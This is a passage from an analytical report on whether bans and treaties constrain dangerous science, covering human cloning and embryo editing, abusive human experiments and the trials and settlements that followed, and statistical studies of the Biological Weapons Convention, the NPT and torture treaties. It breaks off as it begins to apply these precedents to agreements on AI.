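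Before the 2024 attempt, the group found that cloned embryos often developed defective placentas. It therefore moved the part of the cloned embryo that becomes the body into the outer layer of an ordinary embryo, which could form a healthy placenta. One of the 11 transferred embryos produced a surviving monkey, compared with about one in 40 in the better of the 2018 experiments. A single birth is too little evidence to show how much safer the method is.

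If human cloning worked as well as the more successful 2018 monkey experiment, a clinic would need about 23 surrogate mothers for a 90 per cent chance of at least one surviving child. A woman having fertility treatment typically produces 10 to 20 eggs at a time, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, so making 109 embryos would take between 6 and 11 rounds of egg collection even if every egg produced an embryo. Human cloning might work somewhat better than this, because doctors know much more about human fertility treatment than about the monkey equivalent, but it would have to work far better before most doctors would consider it.

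### He Jiankui's edited babies

Of the two technologies, gene editing was the first to produce a human birth. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The medical case for this was poor, because although the girls' father had HIV, clinics could already reliably prevent infection by washing the sperm. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody knew whether the girls were resistant, and it was also unclear what else the editing had changed.

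China already prohibited what He Jiankui did. Health ministry rules from 2003 told fertility clinics not to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, and separate ethical principles on stem cell research forbade anyone to implant embryos used in research. But these were ministerial rules with no criminal penalties of their own. He's team forged an ethics approval. Because China did not allow people with HIV to have fertility treatment, the team also arranged for other men to take the fathers' blood tests. These deceptions suggest that He took the rules seriously enough to evade them, though they did not stop him.

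A reporter at MIT Technology Review, not a regulator, uncovered the experiment by finding an entry for it in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The magazine published the story on 25 November, just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong. The Associated Press, which He Jiankui's publicist had briefed in advance, reported the births within hours. Several American scientists had known something about his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had told the public or managed to stop him. By the time the story was published, the twins had been born and another woman was pregnant with a third edited child.

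In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Prosecutors had to use that charge because editing an embryo was not itself a crime. Under an amendment to China's criminal law that took effect in March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo faces up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, and up to seven if they are especially serious. Ethical guidelines issued in 2024 repeat the ban on using edited embryos to produce a child.

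The amendment also gave China, which is not a party to the Oviedo Convention, a criminal ban on reproductive cloning. A national scandal led to this ban in about two years, after four years of talks at the UN had failed to do so. The scientific response was more ambivalent. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that the organisers of the Hong Kong summit said clinical trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

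Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos for couples with inherited deafness, but the Russian health ministry called clinical use premature and he did not go ahead. Public condemnation and He Jiankui's sentence probably discouraged others. Scientists also learned more about the risks, which alone might have stopped a careful scientist who had no fear of prison. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes studies in which the kind of editing He Jiankui used caused large unintended changes in human embryos, possibly including the loss of whole chromosomes.

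### Companies that want to edit embryos

Base editing, a newer and more precise method, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Hunt reports two new studies that used it on early human embryos. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in the studies, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought gene editing in embryos was a "non-starter", but that the work restored the possibility of using it as a treatment.

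Undark describes three American start-ups that, according to reports in 2025, were already considering embryo editing: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin tests its gene editors on stem cells extracted from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. Tie says she is moving slowly and has no interest in enhancing healthy children.

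All of this laboratory work is legal in the United States if it is privately funded, but clinical trials are blocked. Since December 2015 Congress has included a clause in its spending laws that forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application for a trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify an embryo to carry a heritable change. Such an application counts as never received, so the trial cannot lawfully begin. Baylis and colleagues reasonably count this as a prohibition, but Congress has to keep renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause from a draft, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later.

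Because the clause bars the FDA from considering any application, the agency cannot tell new companies such as Origin what evidence of safety it would want. Tie hopes to produce enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. International bodies have also been slow. The World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021 and recommended a review after three years, but according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, the WHO had published no assessment by the end of 2025. In May 2025 professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, but their call is not binding.

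A company could instead go abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Alta Charo, a specialist in bioethics law, told NPR she feared that "genome-editing tourism" would come next. There is a precedent for going abroad. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy after his team had moved the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg, to avoid passing on a disease carried outside the nucleus. American rules blocked the treatment, so the team transferred the embryo in Mexico. The FDA did not tell Zhang to stop marketing the technique until the child was more than a year old.

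### Why there is no confirmed human clone

Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. A secret success is unlikely because, judging by the monkey experiments, a clinic would also have to hide dozens of failures. It is still possible, since the child would look like a much younger twin of somebody else and the family might not want attention.

Bans may help explain why there is no confirmed human clone. They deter hospitals and universities, which have the most skilled staff and have licences and funding to lose. But bans cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2007 about 140 countries had no law against cloning, and no confirmed clone appeared there either. Many of those countries lacked the necessary laboratories, but an outside team could have travelled to one of these countries, as Zhang's team did to Mexico.

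The failure rate explains the absence of cloned children in countries with and without bans. Animal cloning also fits this explanation. Companies clone dogs, horses and cattle for paying customers, although many of the embryos die, because owners and regulators accept losses that they would never accept with children. The failure rate therefore deters people partly through medical ethics and ordinary law. A doctor who caused a series of late miscarriages and infant deaths could face prosecution and lawsuits even in a country with no law on cloning.

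Bans might also have kept the failure rate high by stopping scientists from practising on people. This effect has probably been small so far, because most of the improvement has to come from work on animals first, and bans on human cloning did not stop the Chinese monkey experiments.

Weak demand could keep human cloning rare, and it gives clinics less reason to accept the legal risk, but it is the least convincing explanation for there being no clones at all. Most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment or donated eggs and sperm, and few people seem to want a genetic copy of themselves. Some people would still want a clone, including parents who have lost a child. The world has about 130 million births a year, so if one in a million were a clone, 130 cloned babies would be born annually.

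These explanations would be easier to tell apart if cloning became safe. If bans are the main obstacle, human clones should appear first in countries without them, while clinics in Britain or China continue to refuse. If the failure rate is the main obstacle, births should begin within a few years of reliable results in monkeys, and some legislatures should reconsider their bans. Langlois notes that people on both sides of the ethical debate mostly agree that cloning is too dangerous to attempt now, so bans might lose part of their support once it is safe. If demand is weak, even a legal and safe clinic should have few customers.

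The most likely result is a small number of clones in countries with permissive laws or none. That would mean that the failure rate had been the main barrier to human cloning until then, and that bans mattered more afterwards. Embryo editing will probably test bans sooner than cloning will, because it already has investors and willing patients, and its safety is improving faster.

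## Human experimentation: official inquiries and court cases

Cloning bans mostly restrain private clinics and universities, but governments ran many of the worst experiments on people, and their officials had little wish to investigate colleagues. Foreign judges first punished people for such experiments after the Second World War. Whether a scientist went on trial depended heavily on who held him and what he knew.

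### Trials for some doctors and immunity for others

In December 1946 an American military tribunal in Nuremberg began the trial of 23 Nazi doctors and officials. No treaty on medical experiments existed, so the judges relied on the laws of war and on principles they thought civilised nations shared. Defence lawyers pointed out that American researchers had infected prisoners with malaria during the war. The judges wrote the Nuremberg Code partly to explain when an experiment was acceptable. In August 1947 they convicted 15 defendants over the experiments, sentencing seven to death and eight to prison. In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (2009), a case about a drug trial in Nigeria, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit traced the modern ban on experiments without consent to the Nuremberg judgment.

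Japan's biological weapons scientists fared much better than the doctors tried at Nuremberg. Unit 731, an army unit in occupied Manchuria, had killed about 3,000 prisoners in experiments, by the usual estimate. In May 1947, while the Nuremberg trial was still under way, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo asked Washington to promise immunity to the unit's former commander, Shiro Ishii, and his colleagues in return for their data. Washington agreed in practice, by treating what they revealed as intelligence and keeping it out of war crimes trials. American scientists who examined the results reported that they could not have obtained such data at home because of "scruples attached to human experimentation".

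The Soviet Union tried 12 Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in December 1949 and sentenced them to between two and 25 years, but sent the survivors home by 1956. American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda, but much of the testimony was accurate. In the early 1980s the journalist John W. Powell published declassified records of the immunity deal. The Soviet secret police had themselves tested poisons on condemned prisoners, but outsiders learned the details only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

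The American government wanted the Japanese data for its own weapons programme and wanted to keep it from the Soviet Union. It had less to gain from sparing the Nuremberg defendants. The two outcomes would have done little to deter a weapons scientist who expected to have something worth trading.

### Four programmes in the United States and Britain

When the United States hanged the seven condemned men in June 1948, its Public Health Service was running experiments in Guatemala that broke the first principle of the Nuremberg Code. *Ethically Impossible* (2011), by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, is the main account. Between 1946 and 1948, a team under John Cutler, working with Guatemalan officials, deliberately exposed 1,308 prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid without their consent. The records show some form of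 treatment for only 678 of them. The team also ran diagnostic tests on 5,128 people, including children, and the testing continued until 1953.

Stephen Hauser, a member of the commission, said that 83 of the subjects had died. According to Al Jazeera's *Panel condemns US syphilis study in Guatemala*, he added that there was too little evidence to confirm that the experiments had killed them. Urdaneta (2011) went further than the evidence in reporting that at least 83 people died "as human guinea pigs".

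The researchers knew the standard they were breaking. In 1943 and 1944 Cutler and several of the same colleagues had infected prisoners in Indiana with gonorrhoea. The planners of that study had insisted on volunteers and drafted a waiver that described the risks in plain language. Joseph Moore, who led the planning, had ruled out psychiatric patients because they could not give voluntary consent. In 1946 Moore chaired the panel that approved the Guatemala research, though its members may not have known that Cutler would use psychiatric patients. Chayes and Chayes usually explain broken rules by ambiguity or incapacity, but neither explanation fits this case.

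Cutler later worked on the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis in Alabama and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The researchers openly published results in medical journals from 1936, and in 1969 a government panel considered the ethics and recommended that the work continue. Peter Buxtun, a health service employee, had been objecting since 1966. He eventually took the story to the Associated Press, which published it in July 1972.

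American officials concealed many of their radiation experiments. In a 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that might provoke public disapproval or lawsuits. A 1986 congressional report on the experiments attracted little attention, but in 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the 18 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium. President Bill Clinton then appointed an advisory committee, which reported in October 1995. It found that most of the experiments had used small amounts of radioactive tracers and had probably caused no physical harm, but that researchers had often failed to obtain consent.

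Many servicemen who were test subjects at Porton Down, Britain's chemical warfare laboratory, later said they had volunteered for what they thought was research on the common cold. Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, died there in May 1953 after scientists put sarin on his arm. A coroner held the inquest in secret and recorded a verdict of misadventure. Police opened an inquiry in 1999 after veterans complained, and in 2004 a jury at a second inquest found that Maddison had been unlawfully killed.

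| Programme | People involved | Delay before exposure | Who exposed it | Payment | Criminal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1946–1948 | 1,308 exposed to infection | 64 years | A historian, Susan Reverby | About $1.8 million pledged for research ethics and disease control; a court dismissed the victims' claim | None |
| Tuskegee, 1932–1972 | 399 men with syphilis, 201 without | 40 years | An employee and a news agency | $10 million settlement in 1974 | None |
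| US radiation experiments, 1944–1974 | Subjects of about 4,000 experiments | 49 years | A newspaper reporter, then the Energy Department | $4.8 million to the families of 12 people; separate settlements for some others | None |
| Porton Down, 1939–1989 | Up to 20,000 servicemen | 46 years from Maddison's death to the police inquiry | Veterans and police | £3 million to 360 veterans in 2008; a separate payment to Maddison's family | None |

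The delays are measured from the start of each programme, except at Porton Down. Guatemala's delay was the longest, and it could easily have been longer. Cutler donated his papers to the University of Pittsburgh in 1990. Reverby found them in June 2003 and presented them to other historians in May 2010, and President Barack Obama apologised to Guatemala that October.

Few of these experiments broke a treaty. The UN covenant that forbids experiments without consent came into force in 1976, so it could have applied only to the later Porton Down tests. The earlier European Convention on Human Rights, which bans inhuman treatment, took effect four months after Maddison died. The four cases are therefore better evidence about codes than about treaties. They suggest that a code without enforcement did little to restrain officials who thought their work important.

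Governments sometimes adopted the rules in ways that made them easy to ignore. In February 1953 the US Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, applied the Nuremberg Code to military research on atomic, biological and chemical weapons, but he did so in a top-secret memorandum that many researchers probably never saw. Five years later the army secretly gave LSD to a sergeant, James Stanley. He sued, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that soldiers could not claim damages for injuries connected with their service. Four justices disagreed, some citing Nuremberg.

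### The drug trial in Kano

In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in northern Nigeria, the American company Pfizer tested the antibiotic Trovan on about 200 sick children in Kano. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, an established drug. According to the families' lawsuit, five children died after taking Trovan and six after taking ceftriaxone. That difference would be too small to show which drug was safer, and the families alleged that Pfizer gave too little ceftriaxone for the comparison to mean anything.

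Their main complaint was about consent. They said nobody had told them the treatment was experimental, or that Médecins Sans Frontières was offering a proven treatment free at the same hospital. They also alleged that Nigerian officials had backdated a letter of ethical approval, and that the hospital had no ethics committee at the time. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said parents had consented orally.

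The families sued in the United States under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law. Both countries had joined the UN covenant, but the United States had declared that people could not enforce it directly in American courts. In 2005 a judge dismissed the case because no single source of international law both bound the United States and gave the families a right to sue.

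In January 2009 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. The majority thought the judge had been wrong to test each document separately. Customary international law grows out of what states do and accept as binding, so the documents had to be read together. The rule also had to pass three tests:

- **Universality.** The covenant had more than 160 parties, and at least 84 countries required consent in their own laws. The judges also relied on the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Oviedo Convention.
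- **Specificity.** The judges considered the ban at least as clear as the old rule against piracy. They limited their ruling to large-scale testing without consent and excluded a doctor's isolated mistake.
- **Mutual concern.** Abuse in one country had to matter to others. Distrust after the Kano trial had reportedly contributed to a boycott of polio vaccination in 2004, and polio from Nigeria spread to 20 countries that had previously been free of it.

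The Oviedo Convention was only supporting evidence, since neither Nigeria nor the United States belongs to it. The judges would almost certainly have reached the same result without it. Losing the covenant would have weakened the families' case more, because it was the only binding agreement on experiments that both countries had joined.

The third judge dissented because he thought this customary law bound states and not private companies, according to a summary by CRIN, a children's rights organisation. The majority answered that Pfizer had allegedly acted with the Nigerian government.

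The ruling decided only that the families could sue, and no court ever decided whether their allegations were true. In July 2009 Pfizer signed a settlement of about $75 million with Kano State, part of it for a fund to compensate families. It settled the American lawsuits in 2011 on confidential terms. In 2013 the Supreme Court sharply restricted the use of the 1789 law for conduct abroad, so families in a similar position would now find it much harder to sue.

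### The European Court and a convention Russia never signed

Vladislav Batalin, a Russian with severe headaches, cut his forearm in May 2005 and ended up in a Moscow psychiatric unit. Staff kept him there for two weeks, refused to let him contact his family and gave him Seroquel, an antipsychotic drug that was new at the time. The head of the hospital later told investigators that a colleague had assigned Batalin to a researcher as a subject in a study of the drug.

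In *Bataliny v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had subjected Batalin, a patient who was forcibly treated and included in research, to inhuman and degrading treatment. The judges quoted the Oviedo Convention at length, although Russia had never signed it, along with the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and UN documents. But they enforced Article 3 of the older European Convention on Human Rights, which does not mention experiments. Batalin would probably have won even without the research, because the judges also found no medical need for the forced treatment.

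The Court ordered Russia to pay him 26,000 euros for all the breaches together, which included unlawful detention and a beating. Russian investigators had charged the head of the hospital over the detention, then dropped the case because the time limit for prosecution had passed. The Court's judgment came ten years after the events and did not send anyone to prison.

In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights declined to give an advisory opinion interpreting the Oviedo Convention's provisions on involuntary psychiatric treatment. The judges accepted that they could give such opinions in principle. They declined this one because the Oviedo Convention leaves the safeguards for these patients largely to national law, and because an opinion might have prejudged later cases under the European Convention on Human Rights. The refusal left the Oviedo Convention with very little case law of its own.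 That convention helps a victim most when a court with jurisdiction under another law wants evidence of what doctors and governments accept.

### What made researchers ask for consent

Funders, medical journals and drug regulators have plausibly changed medical practice much more than treaties have. They usually ask for proof of consent and of approval by an ethics committee, and a researcher without it risks losing a grant, a publication or a product.

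The dates support this view for the United States. Congress required consent in drug trials in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. In 1966 the Public Health Service began to require committee review of the research it funded. That same year, the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 ethically dubious studies in a leading medical journal. Congress wrote committee review into law in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. The United States did not ratify the UN covenant until 1992.

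Regulators also have a penalty that treaty bodies lack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires consent in the trials that companies use to support a new drug, including trials abroad, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explains. A company that ignores this requirement may lose access to the American market, whereas a government that breaks the covenant can expect criticism from the Human Rights Committee.

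Defenders of the international rules reply that regulators took their standard from those rules. The FDA based its first consent rules on the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, and a European Union directive of 2001 adopted Helsinki's principles on consent. This is a good argument, but it shows the influence of codes more than of treaties, because neither the Code nor the Declaration is a treaty. Regulators can also replace one code with another. In 2008 the FDA stopped using the Declaration of Helsinki as its standard for certain foreign trials and adopted guidelines on good clinical practice, which also require consent.

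Treaties could still have led governments to pass consent laws. The court counted at least 84 countries with such laws, about half the number that had joined the covenant. The true share may be higher, but the count is no evidence that ratification reliably produced a law, and some of the laws came before ratification.

Ethics committees have their own weaknesses, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Traskunova v. Russia* (2022) shows. A Russian woman with schizophrenia joined two trials of a new drug and signed a consent form for each. An ethics committee had approved both trials. Doctors were supposed to check her heart before and during the trials, but experts found no record of any heart checks before she fell into a coma in April 2006. She died four days later. The judges found nothing wrong with Russia's written rules but held that Russia had failed to apply them. They also held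 that the woman could not properly weigh the risk because her doctors did not know about her heart disease. By the time of the judgment, the Council of Europe had expelled Russia, and Russia had announced that it would not carry out new rulings.

He Jiankui's team forged an ethics approval before editing embryos, and the alleged backdating in Kano would have served the same purpose. Such forgery also suggests that approval matters, since people do not usually forge documents that nobody asks for. But approval can guarantee little, because a regulator who sees only the document may not notice the forgery.

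Funders, journals and regulators have most power over researchers who need something from them, so they probably deserve most of the credit for better conduct in ordinary medical research. They are much less help against a government that wants the experiment done. A secret military programme can pay its own staff, publish nothing and never apply to sell a drug. In 1931 Germany's interior ministry issued guidelines requiring consent, and the Nazi government never repealed them, but they did not protect prisoners in concentration camps. A treaty should address this problem, but so far there is little evidence that the treaties have solved it.

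### Why the record comes mostly from open societies

Many of the best-documented abuses since 1945 were American or British, partly because reporters, historians and former subjects in those countries could get the evidence. Governments that control their courts and archives may have hidden far more, so the United States and Britain were not necessarily the worst offenders. Even the American commission on Guatemala received no documents from the Guatemalan government, although Guatemalan officials had taken part in the experiments.

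Evidence can be missing or unreliable in open societies too. In 1973 the director of the CIA ordered the destruction of most files on the agency's drug experiments. Some of those experiments had used people who did not know they were subjects. The commission on Guatemala had to rely heavily on reports that Cutler wrote years after the experiments, and it warned that some were inaccurate or incomplete.

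As with secret weapons programmes, long delays before disclosure make recent decades hard to judge. If a secret experiment that began in 1990 took as long to come out as Tuskegee or Guatemala did, the public would learn of it in 2030 or 2054 respectively. Ordinary drug trials are easier to assess because regulators can inspect them while they are running.

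## Statistical studies of treaties and state behaviour

States choose which treaties to join, so comparing members with non-members mixes the treaty's effect with the effects of whatever led them to join. Drug trials avoid this problem by assigning patients to treatment at random. Researchers studying treaties can adjust for differences they can measure, such as wealth or unrest, but not for leaders' private intentions.

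Biological weapons are harder to study statistically than most subjects of treaties. Researchers can count only the programmes that became known, and some of the accusations they rely on are false. Only eight states remain outside the BWC, too few and too unusual to make a good comparison group. Researchers can use earlier decades, when more states were outside the treaty, but they risk mistaking the effects of the Cold War and its end for effects of the treaty.

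### Who started a biological weapons programme

Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, compiled data on which states had pursued or possessed chemical and biological weapons. They mainly wanted to know whether governments treat these as substitutes for nuclear weapons, and included treaty membership only as a background factor. They used a hazard model, which estimates what makes a state that has not yet started a programme more or less likely to start one in a given year. A hazard ratio of 1 means that a characteristic makes no difference, and 0.5 means that it halves the chance of a start.

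On these figures, BWC members were about as likely to start a biological weapons programme as similar non-members (the ratio was 0.94, statistically indistinguishable from 1).

In the Amsterdam doctoral dissertation *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Poor Toulabi (2021) traced the underlying accusations to their sources and found many of them too weak to use. Horowitz and Narang had listed Bulgaria, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam as pursuing biological weapons mainly because the four appeared in a table from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. That office had only collected other people's claims, and warned that its list was "in no way to be considered authoritative". Poor Toulabi also found that the data file behind the published statistics differed from the tables in the article and left out some countries' programmes.

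He then built a new dataset and ran the same model on it, again up to 2000.

| Biological weapons | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
| Period the dataset covers | 1945–2000 | 1946–2010 |
| States that pursued them | 16 | 10 |
| States that possessed them | 11 | 6 |
| Hazard ratio for a state's own BWC membership | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.21 (significant) |
| Hazard ratio for the share of all states that had signed | 0.20 (significant) | 0.49 (not significant) |

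With the new data, BWC members were about a fifth as likely as comparable non-members to start a programme. Much of the change probably comes from Poor Toulabi's removal of nine states from the list of pursuers. At least six of them (Bulgaria, Cuba, Iran, Laos, Libya and Vietnam) were already members when their alleged programmes began, so removing them makes membership look more effective.

The new data are better, but the ratio of 0.21 still rests on very few events. Poor Toulabi could date only seven starts between 1946 and 2010. Three of them, in France, Egypt and North Korea, came before there was a treaty to join in 1972. Iraq started twice, in 1974 and 1985, when it had signed the BWC but not ratified it. Rhodesia, which started in 1976, had a white-minority government that almost no other state recognised. Only South Africa, in 1981, was a party to the treaty when it started.

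If one more party had secretly started a programme, the number of starts by parties would double and the ratio would rise to roughly 0.4. The standard error implies a range of about 0.09 to 0.48, which accounts for chance but not for undiscovered programmes. Where Poor Toulabi could not determine a state's status, as with China, he used Horowitz and Narang's coding in the model.

The model also leaves out the largest known breach of the BWC, the Soviet Union's huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The dataset lists the Soviet Union as possessing biological weapons since 1935, so it could not be counted as starting a programme in the 1970s. Counting only new programmes is a reasonable way to study how weapons spread to new states, but a poor way to measure compliance.

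Poor Toulabi concludes that the BWC did not directly lead any state to give up a programme, though he thinks it plausible that the treaty discouraged other states from starting one. He does not treat the ratio as proof that the BWC works.

He also used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome. The BWC appears in every combination he found for states that gave up biological weapons, but the data included only two such states, the United States and South Africa. He acknowledges that Richard Nixon renounced the American weapons before the treaty existed, and that South Africa ratified the treaty long before giving up its weapons. With only two cases, the method can easily pick out conditions that had little to do with the states' decisions.

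### What the nuclear treaty can add

Researchers have done much more statistical work on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Their results conflict. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a count of 13 quantitative studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies rely on much the same short list of nuclear programmes, so they are far from 13 independent tests.

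Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who made that count, tried to account for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's general willingness to join treaties from the others it had joined, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, because the difference is less likely to arise merely from the NPT attracting governments that readily join treaties.

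But a government can be willing to join treaties in general and still stay out of the NPT because it wants nuclear weapons. India, for example, has joined many treaties but refused to join the NPT. A measure of general willingness doesn't capture that reason, so the estimate of the NPT's effect may include restraint that would have happened anyway.

Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, their result is hard to apply to biological weapons. Bressler (2021), in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that supporters of the NPT say it works partly by reducing uncertainty about what other states are doing, which makes cheating riskier. The NPT does this through inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bressler adds that no state has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. The BWC has no inspections,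 and both the Soviet Union and South Africa had biological weapons while parties to it.

### A review of treaties in every field

The broadest study is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Steven Hoffman, who led it, writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that his team spent ten years on the study, searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

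Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, shipping and security mostly did not. Hoffman and colleagues also compared features of treaty design and found that only enforcement had the potential to make these other treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, therefore recommends enforcement mechanisms for treaties outside trade and finance.

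The finding on enforcement supports Downs and colleagues' argument that demanding treaties need credible punishment. It is unfavourable for the BWC, whose enforcement depends on the Security Council, where five members have a veto. However, states do not choose enforcement at random either. They may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep. If so, adding the same penalties to the BWC would have a smaller effect than the estimated average.

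An average across such different treaties may not mean much. Trade statistics record how much countries buy from each other every year, and a trade agreement can affect those figures quickly. Success is harder to measure for a weapons treaty, which works when nothing happens, or for a torture treaty, which is meant to stop something officials were already hiding. Treaties may therefore seem to work best in the fields with the best data, and a study that finds no effect may have had data too poor to detect one. The 224 studies also cover a tiny and unrepresentative share of the world's treaties, whose number Hoffman puts at more than 250,000.

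Harmful effects are even harder to establish. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that child labour probably increased because of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A treaty could conceivably do that, but recorded child labour may also rise because governments that join start counting child workers more carefully. Nearly every state has joined the convention, so there are hardly any non-members to compare with members.

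### Torture as the nearest evidence on human experiments

Researchers score governments every year on their use of torture but have no comparable scores for experiments without consent. The torture scores are the closest substitute, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids both practices in the same article, and in both cases officials abuse people in their power and have reason to hide it.

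In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly four decades in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. She scored countries on torture using the US State Department's annual human rights reports. After adjusting for factors such as war, wealth and democracy, she found that ratification was seldom associated with better behaviour and sometimes with worse. Hathaway suggested that, because hardly anyone checks what a government does after ratifying, it can earn credit for ratifying and then face less pressure to change.

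Beth Simmons, who together with Daniel Hopkins had argued that treaties can both screen and constrain their members, objected to looking for the same effect in every country. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), she found that ratifying the UN Convention against Torture made little difference in stable democracies, which had less to change, or in stable dictatorships, where nobody could use the treaty against the government. Torture declined after ratification in countries between these extremes, especially those moving towards democracy, where victims could invoke the treaty in court and campaigners could demand that the government keep its word.

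To deal with selection, Simmons used factors that affect whether a country ratifies but should not directly affect torture, such as how difficult its constitution makes ratification. This works only if those factors have no other connection with torture, but they may have one, since a constitution that gives parliament a say over treaties may also give it more control over the police.

Her explanation fits some of the cases on human experiments. Vladislav Batalin, the Russian psychiatric patient, won because he knew what doctors had done to him and had a court to go to. The people whom Americans infected in Guatemala had neither that knowledge nor a court to go to during the experiments. Her explanation gives less reason for hope about the BWC, because a secret weapons programme often has no identifiable victims who could sue, at least until somebody uses the weapon.

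Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that the organisations that report on torture now look harder, have more sources and count more kinds of treatment as abuse. Suppose a government tortured 100 people in 1980 and observers learned of 20, but in 2000 it tortured 50 and they learned of 40. Torture would have halved while the number of reported cases doubled. More states ratified treaties over the same period, so a researcher who trusted the reports could wrongly conclude that ratification leads governments to torture more.

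Fariss built a statistical model that let the standard for these reports change from year to year. He assumed that the standard for recording large-scale killings, which are harder to hide, had stayed the same, and used those records as a baseline. By his estimates, respect for human rights had improved since about 1980, and ratifying the torture convention was associated with better behaviour.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov disputed this in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They replaced the data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers and still got Fariss's upward trend. The trend therefore came from the decline in mass killing, and we can infer little from that about whether police torture fewer prisoners or doctors experiment on fewer people without consent. Fariss seems right that the old scores were unreliable, but his own scores are weak evidence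 that torture has declined.

Changing standards can distort data on biological weapons too. A researcher who used the State Department's findings as data would record improvements in China and Iran between 2005 and 2025, but all that changed may have been how American analysts judged the evidence.

### What would help with biological weapons

Biological weapons programmes are rare, which limits any statistical method. Suppose that without the BWC its members would have started three programmes over 30 years, and that the treaty prevents half of such starts. If starts are independent, the chance of seeing exactly one would be about 33 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent if the treaty did nothing. Seeing one start would then be weak evidence that the treaty works, and in reality nobody knows how many programmes its members would have started without it.

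Current data are therefore compatible with the BWC preventing most new programmes or hardly any. More sophisticated models of the same cases will not narrow this range much, but better information about the cases could, especially if governments opened more of their archives. Records of officials who considered a programme and decided against it would be particularly useful, because present datasets do not distinguish their governments from those that never considered one.

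Most datasets record a programme as present or absent, although the evidence ranges from a president's confession to an anonymous leak. Researchers could also make better use of this evidence by giving each case a probability and reporting how much their results change when they leave out the doubtful ones. Poor Toulabi makes this easier by publishing notes on how he judged each country, so that others who disagree about Cuba or China can repeat the analysis with their own judgements.

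Smaller duties under the BWC would be much easier to study, because parties differ widely in whether they submit their yearly reports and pass the national laws that Article IV requires. The treaty's Implementation Support Unit could run an experiment. It has too few staff to help every government at once, so it could draw lots among the parties that want help with their reports and assist half of them first. The experiment would not show whether the reports were true, but if the governments helped first then reported more often than those still waiting, that would be good evidence that lack of capacity had kept them from reporting, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

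## What these precedents show for agreements on AI

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system may become, so nobody can study whether governments would comply with one. People who write about AI agreements use evidence from older technologies instead. They usually cite the Biological Weapons Convention to argue that a treaty needs inspectors, and human cloning to argue that the world can reject a technology altogether.

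### Whether the BWC proves the need for inspectors

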